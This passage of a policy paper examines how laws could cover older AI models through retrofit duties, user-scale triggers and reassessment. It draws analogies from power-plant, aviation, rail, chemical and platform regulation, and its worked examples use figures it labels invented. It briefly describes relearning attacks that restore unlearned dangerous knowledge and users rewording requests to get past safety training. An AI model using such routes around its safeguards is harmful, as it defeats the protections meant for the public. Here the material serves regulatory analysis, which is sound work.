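However, a failed test doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then trained them again on some of those facts. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they couldn't have worked out from the ones in the new training, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights in some form. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a review of this research, reports that even a little training on harmless, unrelated text can bring dangerous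 knowledge back. Some methods resist this better, but they are less efficient, less stable or worse for the model's ordinary skills. Researchers were still working on the problem in May 2026 (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026).

Unlearning is more useful for a hosted model than for downloaded copies, which no single company controls. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the developer sells that service, and the developer can stop selling it for older models. But a regulator shouldn't treat a model that has unlearned something as equal to one that never learned it. If a developer relies on unlearning to comply, the regulator should ask it to briefly retrain a copy of the model and test that copy too.

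Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data from the start seems to work much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without texts about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such texts. But this method requires training a new model, so a duty to change the training data would require developers to replace the old one.

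### How safe the old model has to become

Suppose new models must block 99 percent of dangerous requests in an official test. An old model can block 95 percent with a filter, and 97 percent if the developer also retrains it, but never 99 percent. Each month, the filter costs $0.5 million and prevents $2 million of harm. Retraining would cost the equivalent of another $0.6 million a month and prevent only another $0.3 million of harm. (These figures and those for AI models and laws below are invented.) The developer's duty depends on which standard the law uses.

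| Standard | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The same result as a new model | Withdraw the old model |
| The best safeguards that it can add | Add the filter and retrain |
| Whatever passes a cost-benefit test | Add only the filter |

Requiring older models to achieve the same result as new ones is the easiest standard to enforce, because the regulator can use one test for every model. It also removes any advantage from being old. But if older models can't achieve that result, the retrofit duty effectively requires retiring them by the deadline.

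If the law requires the best safeguards available, more models can stay in service, but the regulator has to find out which safeguards are possible. The developer knows the most about its model but benefits from claiming that little can be done. The regulator can check this claim against the safeguards other developers have added to models of a similar age.

A cost-benefit test avoids wasteful work, such as the retraining in this example. But someone has to estimate how much harm each safeguard would prevent, and for AI such estimates are often little more than guesses. A developer that doesn't want to add a safeguard could dispute the estimates for years.

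Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule, the commission generally can't require a change to a licensed reactor unless the change would substantially increase protection and the benefit justifies the cost. But it must ignore cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of 31 American reactors, at about $15 million each. The benefits the staff could quantify didn't cover the cost, and the commission never required the filters. Safeguards against a rare AI disaster would face the same difficulty, which is a good reason for a rule on older models to combine a cost-benefit test with a minimum level of protection that applies regardless of cost.

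### Power plants from 1962 to 1977

In 1977, the US Congress ordered some large power plants and factories to cut the pollution that spoiled views in national parks and wilderness areas. The duty covered plants that existed in August 1977 and had been running for no more than 15 years. Newer plants already faced stricter limits, and Congress presumably expected the older ones to close soon.

These plants had to install the "best available retrofit technology", a standard closer to a cost-benefit test than to a requirement for the best equipment at any price. The states, which made most of the decisions, had to consider the cost, other environmental effects, equipment already in place, the plant's remaining life and how much clearer the air would become.

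The law had little effect for decades because Congress created a retrofit duty but left others to decide what it required at each plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't issue its main rule on regional haze until 1999, or detailed guidelines for choosing equipment until 2005. States had to submit their plans by December 2007, and most missed the deadline. By then, the plants were at least about 30 years old.

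Disputes over these decisions also involved large sums. In 2011, the EPA ordered the San Juan coal plant in New Mexico to install equipment to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions on all four units. The EPA estimated the cost at $345 million, while the plant's operator expected at least $750 million. Under a later settlement, the owners closed two units in 2017 and installed cheaper equipment on the other two. The rest of the plant closed in 2022.

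Oregon's 2009 plan would have required about $500 million of equipment to keep the Boardman coal plant running until 2040. The owner instead agreed to stop burning coal there in 2020 and to use cheaper controls until then. The early closing date made the expensive equipment much harder to justify, because $500 million comes to $25 million a year over 20 years but $125 million a year over four.

An AI developer could use the same argument for almost any old model, since most hosted models have short lives. It could promise to retire a model next year, avoid the retrofit, and then change its mind. The EPA's guidelines deal with this by requiring an enforceable closing date if a short remaining life affects the decision, and an AI law should do the same.

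It is hard to say how much this duty alone improved air quality, because cheap gas was closing coal plants anyway and the EPA let many states rely on emissions trading instead of deciding on equipment for each power plant.

### Airliners after TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996, the centre fuel tank of a Boeing 747 exploded soon after take-off from New York, killing all 230 people on TWA Flight 800. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, asked for design changes on new planes and, "where feasible", on existing ones, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*.

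The FAA concentrated first on sparks. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that nothing in their designs could ignite the vapour in a tank. Manufacturers found and fixed many problems, but reports kept coming in of others the reviews had missed. For example, a badly fitted screw in one type of fuel pump could come loose, fall into the windings and cause a spark. The FAA concluded that nobody would ever find every source of ignition.

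The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) required a second layer of protection on about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing planes. The added equipment had to either make the fuel vapour less likely to ignite, usually by lowering its oxygen content, or keep a spark from causing an explosion. A filter can similarly add a second layer of protection to an AI model, because users keep finding new wordings that get around its safety training. Users can sometimes get around the filter too.

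FlightGlobal reported that manufacturers had two years to work out which planes needed changes, and airlines then had seven years to make those changes. The equipment cost about $150,000 to $400,000 per plane. FlightGlobal put the total for existing planes at $435 million over 35 years, or $1 billion with new planes included. The FAA expected the rule to prevent one or two accidents over the 35 years, and estimated that losing one large, full plane would cost society at least $1.2 billion.

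The FAA decided that the benefits of the new equipment justified the costs, assuming that earlier measures against sparks would prevent half of future explosions. The airlines' trade association estimated 90 percent, in which case the equipment wouldn't have been worth the money. Sandia National Laboratories studied the question and thought the FAA's figure was reasonable. No American airliner has since been lost to such an explosion, but these accidents were so rare that there could easily have been none even without the rule.

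The FAA required manufacturers to develop the equipment and instructions, and airlines to install the equipment, because an airline can't easily design a nitrogen system for a Boeing 737. A company that sells a CV-screening tool built on someone else's model is in the same position as the airline. Requiring that company to retrofit its tool may achieve little unless the model's developer has to supply a filter, or at least the information needed to build one.

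Manufacturers didn't have to design equipment for the oldest planes, those built before 1992, because many of them had little passenger service left. Airlines could also turn an unmodified plane into a freighter, which put far fewer people at risk.

### Rail tank cars

Many American trains carried oil and ethanol in the DOT-111, an old type of tank car with a fairly thin shell and often no protection for its ends and valves. After several fires, including one that killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, the US Department of Transportation introduced a stronger design in May 2015. Owners also had to fit existing cars with the same main components, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

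New rail tank cars need shells 9/16 of an inch thick, but retrofitted cars can keep shells of 7/16 of an inch. Owners could add shields, insulation and better valves to an old car, but giving it a thicker shell would have meant building most of a new one. So regulators required the best safeguards that owners could reasonably add and accepted a somewhat weaker car.

In December 2015, Congress revised the schedule through the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act. The regulator, PHMSA, put the new dates into effect in *Hazardous Materials FAST Act Requirements for Flammable Liquids and Rail Tank Cars* (2016). The earliest dates are for crude oil. The table shows the dates for DOT-111 cars without an outer jacket, using figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Progress Toward Safer Rail Tank Cars Transporting Flammable Liquids* (2025).

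| Cargo | When these cars must stop carrying it | Number still carrying only this cargo in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | January 2018 | 0 |
| Ethanol | May 2023 | 0 |
| Other flammable liquids, most dangerous group | May 2025 | 55 |
| Other flammable liquids, less dangerous groups | May 2029 | 7,828 |

By 2024, the industry had met every deadline that had passed. The number of cars meeting the new standard had risen from fewer than 2,000 in 2015 to 73,757, or 73 percent of all cars carrying flammable liquids. Falling demand helped, since the number of cars carrying crude oil dropped by two thirds between 2019 and 2024. The government estimated that the whole 2015 rule, including a brake requirement it later dropped, would cost about $2.5 billion over 20 years and bring benefits of $0.9 billion to $2.9 billion, so the rule might not have passed a strict cost-benefit test.

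Much of the improvement in the tank car fleet came from replacing old cars. Of the cars that met the new standard by about 2022, 56 percent were new and 44 percent were retrofits, according to Railway Age's *BTS Issues Report on Fleet Composition of Tank Cars Carrying Flammable Liquids*. For 2025, workshops expected to build 3,546 new cars and retrofit 890. Owners could also scrap an old car or use it for cargo the rule didn't cover.

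Ranking cars by cargo has a weakness, because one train can carry several cargoes. In July 2024, a train with both old and new types of tank car derailed in North Dakota. The NTSB found that burning methanol heated other cars until they released ammonia, a poisonous gas. Methanol belongs to the less dangerous groups, for which old cars remain legal until 2029. The derailment shows that a lower-priority cargo can set off a more serious accident, though it isn't a clean comparison of old and new cars.

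An AI law could also rank uses by danger and limit older models without new safeguards to the less dangerous ones. Such a model might keep sorting product descriptions for a shop but have to stop chatting with the public. This only works if the developer or the shop controls what reaches the model, because a user with open access can move from product descriptions to viruses in the next message.

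### When a retrofit leads to replacement

The company from the earlier example still prefers Model A, which is exempt and earns $10 million a month, to Model B, which earns $9 million a month after the cost of its safeguards. It plans to retire A after 24 months. Suppose a new law requires the company to add safeguards to A from month 6. These have a one-time cost of $6 million, plus $1 million a month, and they halve A's harm from $4 million to $2 million a month.

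With the safeguards, A would earn $9 million a month, the same as B, but the company would also have to pay the $6 million for the retrofit. It therefore switches to B instead. The retrofit duty thus reduces harm by causing the company to retire A, and the harm falls to $1 million a month, lower than it would have been with A retrofitted.

If the safeguards cost only $3 million once and $0.5 million a month, A would earn $9.5 million a month. Over the remaining 18 months, it would bring in $9 million more than B, well above the one-time cost of $3 million, so the company would keep A and make it safer.

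The table compares the results from month 6 to month 24, in millions of dollars. It uses the earlier estimates of $30 million to move customers with six months' notice and $6 million with 24 months' notice.

| | No retrofit duty | Expensive retrofit | Cheap retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Keeps A as it is | Switches to B | Keeps A with safeguards |
| Company's earnings | 180 | 162 | 168 |
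| Harm to others | 72 | 18 | 36 |
| Cost of moving customers | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Value to society | 102 | 114 | 126 |

The duty helps in both cases, but society gains most when the company keeps A and adds the safeguards. B would still cause less harm than A with safeguards, but keeping A gives customers more time to move. If moving cost nothing, switching to B at month 6 would be better.

The company's choice depends more on the monthly cost than on the price of installation. At $0.5 million a month, it keeps A as long as installation costs less than $9 million. At $1 million a month, it switches even if installation is very cheap. The choice also depends on the time left, because if the company had planned to keep A for only five more months, the extra $2.5 million from A wouldn't have covered the cheap retrofit.

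A legislature often can't predict whether a developer will retrofit an older model or retire it, because it doesn't know what each model earns. It should therefore protect customers from sudden withdrawal even if it expects developers to add the safeguards. For example, it could require developers to choose between retrofit and retirement by month 3 and tell their customers at once.

### Applying only some duties to older products

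The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, treats older products differently depending on the duty. From 11 December 2027, new products must meet security requirements for their design, and manufacturers must handle flaws discovered later. Products already on the market before that date have to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A substantial modification is one that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose, according to Springlex's *Article 69 Transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the text.

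The duty to report security problems has no such exemption. Since 11 September 2026, it has applied regardless of when the manufacturer sold the product, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). Manufacturers must report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

If a company sold a home router in 2024 and learns in December 2026 that criminals are using a flaw in it, the company must warn the authorities and affected users, but the Act doesn't require it to fix the flaw. Users can at least disconnect the router, and bad publicity may persuade the company to repair it. But manufacturers have to report only the flaws they know about, which gives them a reason not to look for problems in old products.

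For AI, this division is sensible for reporting, which costs about the same for old and new models. It would be too lenient for safeguards around the model, because a filter can be added to a hosted model without the new hardware that better router security may require. An AI law could require reporting immediately, and could require filters, access limits and protection of the weights within a few months. It could then require further safety training at the developer's next large update, when the extra cost is lower.

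Such a law would also need to make clear that adding a safeguard doesn't end the rest of an old model's exemption. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, a security update that only reduces risk, without changing the product's purpose, isn't a substantial modification. An AI law should put an equivalent rule in a binding article.

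## Triggers based on scale of deployment

A scale trigger applies a rule to a product once its use reaches a stated level, regardless of when the product was released. Suppose a law covers every AI model with at least 1 million monthly users. (This law and the other figures in the AI examples below are invented.) If Larch 1, the older model from the first example, has 3 million monthly users, its developer has to comply, just as it would for Larch 2. The law needs no cut-off date, so a developer can't avoid it by releasing a model early.

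Basing triggers on use makes sense because harm tends to grow with use, while much of the cost of a safeguard doesn't. If one conversation in a million helps someone commit fraud, a model with a billion conversations each month contributes to about 1,000 frauds in that month, and a model with 10 million contributes to about ten.

If a law applies only to widely used models, new models are exempt until they reach that scale. A legislature that wants safeguards from release can apply its rule to all new models and use the trigger only to end the exemption for older ones. The cut-off date then exempts only older models that few people use.

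### What the threshold can measure

A threshold on the model can be based on its number of users, the amount of text it processes or the computing power spent running it. These measures can differ widely. Two old models might each have a million users, but if one answers a few questions a day for each user and the other runs coding agents all night, the coding model could process a hundred times as much text. Computing power also reflects how long a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning time reliably improves results on many tasks, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). But computing power falls when the developer installs more efficient chips, so a model could drop below the threshold with no change in use.

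A threshold can be based on a company's revenue or research spending. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Such figures are easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and one threshold covers all of a company's models. But they don't measure how many people use a particular model, which may be 200 for a rich company's old model and millions for a small company's only model.

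Training compute, which the EU and several American states use, measures the work that went into building a model. It stays the same whether ten people use the model or ten million, so it doesn't measure deployment.

### Chemicals and the one-tonne threshold

The European Union used volume to end an exemption for older chemicals. Under the old rules, companies had to notify authorities of a new chemical and test it before selling as little as 10 kilograms a year. The roughly 100,000 chemicals on the market by September 1981 were exempt, and they made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. In the 1990s, authorities chose about 140 of them for full risk assessments, but progress was slow, partly because the authorities had to do most of the work. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep using untested old chemicals instead of developing new ones, which is another case of new-source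 bias.

The REACH regulation, which took effect in June 2007, put old and new chemicals under one rule. A company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. Companies that notified the agency of their existing chemicals in 2008 got extra time to register them, and how much they got depended on volume and hazard.

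| Deadline | Yearly volume per company | Lower volume for known hazards | Chemicals registered for this deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | 1 tonne for chemicals known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm; 100 tonnes for those very toxic to aquatic life with lasting effects | About 4,300 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | None | About 2,900 |
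| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more | None | About 11,100 |

Volume is a rough measure of how many people and places a chemical reaches, but it doesn't measure how much harm each kilogram does. Two tonnes of a substance that causes cancer can be worse than 2,000 tonnes of a mild one, so legislators gave the most hazardous chemicals the earliest deadline even at low volumes. They also required companies to get permission to use chemicals on a special list of very dangerous substances, with no general minimum tonnage.

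The hazard rule had a gap because it applied only to hazards that someone had already identified. If nobody had tested a dangerous chemical, companies that sold little of it could wait until 2018. An AI law that sets an earlier deadline for "known dangerous" models would have the same gap, and would give developers a reason not to test their older models.

By the last deadline, companies had registered 21,551 chemicals, including some between deadlines. Legislators never postponed these deadlines, although they did postpone the ones for medical devices. One reason is that manufacturers didn't have to wait for an assessor to approve their data. For years, the agency relied mostly on software to check that registrations were complete, and it examined the content of only a small share of registrations.

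Data quality suffered. In 2018, the agency examined 286 registrations in depth and found important safety information missing from 211. It had chosen many of them because it suspected gaps, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. The law originally required the agency to examine 5 percent of registrations, and the European Commission raised this to 20 percent in 2020. AI developers could also meet a deadline by filing a poor test report, so a regulator needs enough staff to read at least the reports on the most widely used models.

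REACH requires more data as volume rises. A company that sells 5 tonnes of a chemical a year may need only basic data, while one that sells 5,000 may need long-term toxicity studies. But each company's tonnage is counted separately. Ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms a year don't have to register the chemical, even though 9 tonnes reach the market. Similarly, if many companies each run their own copy of a downloadable AI model, each could stay below a deployment threshold even if the model's total use is far above it.

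### Forty-five million users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission designates them. Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, pay for a yearly outside audit and give researchers access to data.

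A service's age doesn't affect whether it is designated. The first 19 designations, in April 2023, included Wikipedia, which had been online since 2001. Temu, a shopping platform, began operating in the EU only that month, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The Commission designated it the following year, and by October 2024 Temu reported 93.7 million users. In the same report, the Commission concluded that the threshold was working well and should stay at 45 million users.

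Companies count their own users and publish a monthly average every six months. Anyone who uses the service at least once in a month counts for that month. A company should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop only once if it can, and it may leave out bots. The Commission can use other information if it doubts a company's figure. In 2023, Pornhub reported about 33 million EU users, but the Commission designated it anyway, and its owner challenged the designation in court.

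Disputes also arise over which users count. Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside other sellers' products, had about 83 million users. It argued that only about 31 million counted, because the law covers only the part of the site that other sellers use. In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count them all, because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products. An AI developer that doesn't record which model answered each request could likewise have all its users counted, which would give it a reason to keep records.

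That month, Meta and TikTok won a different case. The Commission charges large platforms a supervision fee based partly on their user numbers, and the court held that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its counting method. For an AI trigger to survive such challenges, a legislature should put the counting rules in the law or clearly state who may write them.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive such a status. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives the companies' own figures for the three services designated that day. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users, Reddit had at most 57.2 million and the game platform Roblox had 46.6 million. Roblox would have been below the threshold if its count had been 4 percent lower.

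The figure for ChatGPT excludes people who chat with the model but never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users only a slice of its EU user base. This exclusion made no difference for ChatGPT, which had more than three times as many search users as the threshold requires. But a chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 40 million search the web, would fall below the threshold even though its total number of users is well above it.

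The duties apply to the service, so they can cover an old model running in it as well as a new one. OpenAI couldn't leave an old model out of its risk assessment just because only one user in a thousand chooses it. It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The duties start in January 2027, so the Commission hasn't yet had to settle this.

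### Designation by impact under the AI Act

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can place a general-purpose model under the heavier duties for systemic risk even if its training compute is below the Act's threshold. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can start this process on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and the duties apply once the Commission informs the provider.

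Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market, along with technical features such as the number of parameters and test results. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.

A model from 2024 that 15,000 European companies use would meet this criterion. But the presumption covers only one item on the list, and the Commission still has to judge the model as a whole. The Commission may also struggle to designate a popular but fairly weak model, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. That suggests popularity isn't enough, although Article 51 refers to capabilities "or an impact". A court might have to decide how much a model's reach can count toward designation.

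The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model in this way. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, and most leading models exceed the compute threshold anyway. Designation also wouldn't clearly override the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025. After that deadline, designation could become useful for old models with modest training compute and many business customers.

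### The debate over 10^25 operations

Most models enter the systemic-risk category through the compute threshold. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. The Commission hadn't committed to doing so, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

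The argument for a higher threshold is that legislators wanted to regulate a small group of models, and the group keeps growing as computing gets cheaper. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) shows that even the American threshold of 10^26 has this problem. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that has to review 200 models has less time for the few most dangerous ones.

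But some dangerous models may need less training than the threshold assumes. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that thresholds based on training will miss more of what matters if more of the progress comes from longer reasoning. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many larger models in maths and coding, but training it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

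Training is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to write practice problems for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count that computing. Still, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that regulators can measure and verify training compute fairly easily, and that developers can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can know a model's user numbers or test results that early.

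Raising the threshold could create a new exemption for legacy models. Caputo counts GPT-4, from 2023, among the systemic-risk models under the Act. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so if the threshold were 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4 and similar models, however many people still used them.

An older model could also leave the category even if the threshold stays the same. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" will rise over time. A developer notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models at the time. A model from 2024 might therefore escape the heavier duties in 2027 because newer models have overtaken it, even though it is still as capable of helping with a cyberattack as it was in 2024.

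If a higher compute threshold releases an older model from the heavier duties, the Commission could still designate it later because of its reach. A clearer solution would be to raise the compute threshold only if a user threshold is added at the same time, so that an older model keeps those duties while many people use it.

### Regulating large developers

Ball, an AI policy researcher, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their example law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

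Their practical arguments are that companies change more slowly than models and that legislators understand a spending figure better than a technical one. They add that a high threshold spares start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the developers that matter most.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from how a company works as a whole. A thief could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep models secure. A company could also combine a capable model with a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, which might be more dangerous than either model alone. Regulators who examined only one model at a time would miss these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

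For legacy models, the main advantage, as with California's duties on developers, is that a model's age doesn't matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large developer could report regularly on new dangers in any model it is training, storing or deploying. This duty would cover an updated model without a dispute over whether the update made it a new model.

A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to handle this. Banking law, for instance, can treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

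A more serious objection, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well below the threshold. If a developer that spends $50 million a year can build a model that helps terrorists make a virus, a rule for the largest companies won't prevent it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

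The threshold based on current research spending also has a gap for old models, because a company needs very little research to keep selling a finished model. A company that stops building frontier models and cuts its research budget to $200 million would fall outside the law, even if millions of people still used its models. An old model could also escape the law if its developer sold it to a small company that does no research. A law could close this gap by keeping the developer's duties attached to any model with many users, even after the developer shrinks or sells the model.

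### Dangerous models with few users

Some models can do serious harm even with few users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected partners in 2026 because criminals might use it for cyberattacks. A law that applied only above 1 million users would not have covered that model. Anthropic's restrictions lowered the risk, but another developer could offer a similar model to 300 customers without such precautions.

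User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of mass casualties because one user may be enough to cause them. If a model helps a single customer build a weapon that kills thousands, it hardly matters whether the developer has 300 other customers or 3 million. A scale trigger works better for harms like fraud, bad medical advice or unhealthy attachment, which tend to grow with the number of conversations.

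A developer might also take an old model off the market and keep using it internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, with no outside users and perhaps a few dozen employees working with it. A threshold based on the amount of text processed or the computation used to run the model could cover this use, provided the developer has to count its own requests. California already requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, regardless of the number of users.

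### Splitting traffic and staying below the line

A developer with 2.1 million users on one old model could make three slightly different versions and move 700,000 people to each. If the law counted each version separately, none would reach a threshold of 1 million users. The European Commission's broad definition of a model would prevent this, because all three versions come from the same main training run. A user threshold should also combine the users of such versions.

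Counting a model's users is harder when a chatbot sends each request to one of several models. The same person may use three models in an afternoon without knowing it. Counting that person as a user of all three makes the total three times too high, but counting them for only one lets the developer choose which. Text is easier to count because each token (a word or part of a word) comes from a particular model. Alternatively, the law could base the trigger on the number of people using the whole chatbot and apply the duty to every model in it.

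Companies can also try to stay just below a threshold. Many French labour rules, such as the duty to set up a works council, applied to companies with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. Some productive companies seemed to stay small to avoid the rules. The study estimated that, for larger companies, the cost of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

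Some of these companies may have reported fewer employees than they had, since the drop at 50 employees is much weaker in French payroll records than in companies' tax filings. Telegram may be a similar case under the Digital Services Act. It reported 41 million EU users in early 2024, just under the threshold of 45 million, and later said only that it was well below that threshold. The Commission began checking whether its figures were right.

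Turning away users would usually be an expensive way for an AI developer to avoid a safeguard. Model A, the older model from the earlier example, earns $10 million a month from 5 million users, or $2 per user. Suppose a filter costs $3 million to install, plus $100,000 a month for staff and 8 cents per user per month for computing. If A had 1.1 million users, the developer would lose $200,000 a month by getting below 1 million. The filter would cost about $355,000 a month over 18 months, including installation, so the developer would turn users away. With 1.2 million users, shrinking would lose the developer $400,000 a month and save only about $363,000, so it would keep the users and add the filter.

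Companies would therefore deliberately cut user numbers only for models slightly above the threshold. Moving users to a twin model or reporting a low figure costs much less, so regulators should worry more about these tactics. A law can also make the threshold less important by introducing duties in steps, as REACH does. It might require incident reports once a model has 100,000 users, a filter at 1 million and independent testing at 5 million. A company would then save less by staying below any one step.

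### When use falls

Suppose the law requires the filter once a model has 1 million users, and the developer of A installs it. Two years later, most customers have moved to newer models, and A has 800,000 users left. The duty lapses and the developer switches the filter off.

Model A caused $4 million of harm a month when it had 5 million users and no filter, or 80 cents per user. The filter halved this to 40 cents. Once the developer removes the filter, average harm returns to its pre-law level of 80 cents per user. Total harm is lower than before the law only because fewer people use A. It may be higher than the average suggests, since criminals have a reason to stay with a model that has no filter.

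The table compares the harm the filter prevents with what it costs to run, in thousands of dollars a month.

| Monthly users of A | Harm without filter | Harm prevented by filter | Running cost of filter | Is the filter worth running? | Does a plain threshold of 1 million require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 million | 640 | 320 | 164 | Yes | No |
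| 0.2 million | 160 | 80 | 116 | No | No |

At 0.8 million users, the developer saves $164,000 a month by removing the filter, and other people suffer $320,000 more harm. A lower exit threshold would prevent this. The filter prevents more harm than it costs as long as A has more than about 310,000 users, so the law could require it from 1 million users and end the duty at 300,000.

The entry threshold is higher than the exit threshold because the filter costs $3 million to install. Before installation, the benefit has to cover both that and the running cost. With 18 months of use ahead, that takes about 830,000 users. After installation, the benefit only has to cover the running cost. If most of the running cost were staff time, which doesn't fall with use, the exit threshold would have to be higher.

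Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission instead ends a designation after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. By November 2025, it had made 25 designations and ended one. The waiting period stops a service from moving in and out of the rules with brief dips in users, including deliberate ones. But for A it would only postpone the problem, since the developer could remove the filter after twelve months at 0.8 million users.

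France takes the opposite approach for many of its employee thresholds. Since 2020, a company generally has to stay at or above the threshold for five years in a row before the duty applies, and a single year below it resets the count. This helps growing companies that worry about the cost of hiring one more person. A five-year wait would be a poor choice for AI models, because many hosted models would be retired before it ended.

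A law could also make the duty permanent once a model has passed the threshold. This would be simple to enforce and would remove any reason for the developer to reduce the model's use later, but it would keep the filter running at 0.2 million users, where it costs more than the harm it prevents. The developer might retire the model instead, which could hurt the few customers who still depend on it.

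None of these exit rules covers a dangerous model that never had many users. The law should therefore include a hazard override, which applies the duty at any scale if a model can give serious help with threats such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. REACH's early deadline depended on known hazards, so an AI law should require every developer to run a short standard test on its older models, including those with few users. A model that fails would need the safeguards immediately, while the others could stay exempt until their use reached the threshold.

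## Periodic reassessment and reopeners

A hazard test records what a model can do on the day the developer runs the test. If criminals find a new use for the model a year later, the regulator needs a way to reassess it.

Suppose a regulator approves Larch 1, the fictional older model, on 1 January 2028. If the approval expires after two years, the developer must apply for renewal and prove that the model still meets the standard. If the regulator instead schedules a review for January 2030, the approval stays in force, and the regulator usually has to prove that something is wrong before it can restrict the model. If criminals use the model in a serious attack before January 2030, a reopener lets the regulator revise the approval early, but the regulator must show that the attack justifies the change.

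| Form of review | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires unless renewed | The developer, that the model still meets the standard | The approval ends |
| Scheduled review | Usually the regulator, that the model no longer meets the standard | The approval stays in force |
| Reopener | The regulator, that the event occurred and justifies a change | The approval stays in force |

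A legislature can also mix these features. The US Congress made drug companies prove that their old products worked, but the products stayed on sale until the regulator decided. American water permits usually remain in effect after their expiry dates.

### Sixty-two thousand old chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 grandfathered more than 62,000 chemicals already in use. Congress never told EPA to rank or evaluate them, according to a legal article republished by Mondaq. EPA could restrict an old chemical only if it proved an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome remedy. This was a reopener with a heavy burden of proof and no timetable. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most uses of asbestos. An appeals court struck down most of the ban two years later, and EPA didn't restrict another existing chemical under that power until Congress had changed the law.

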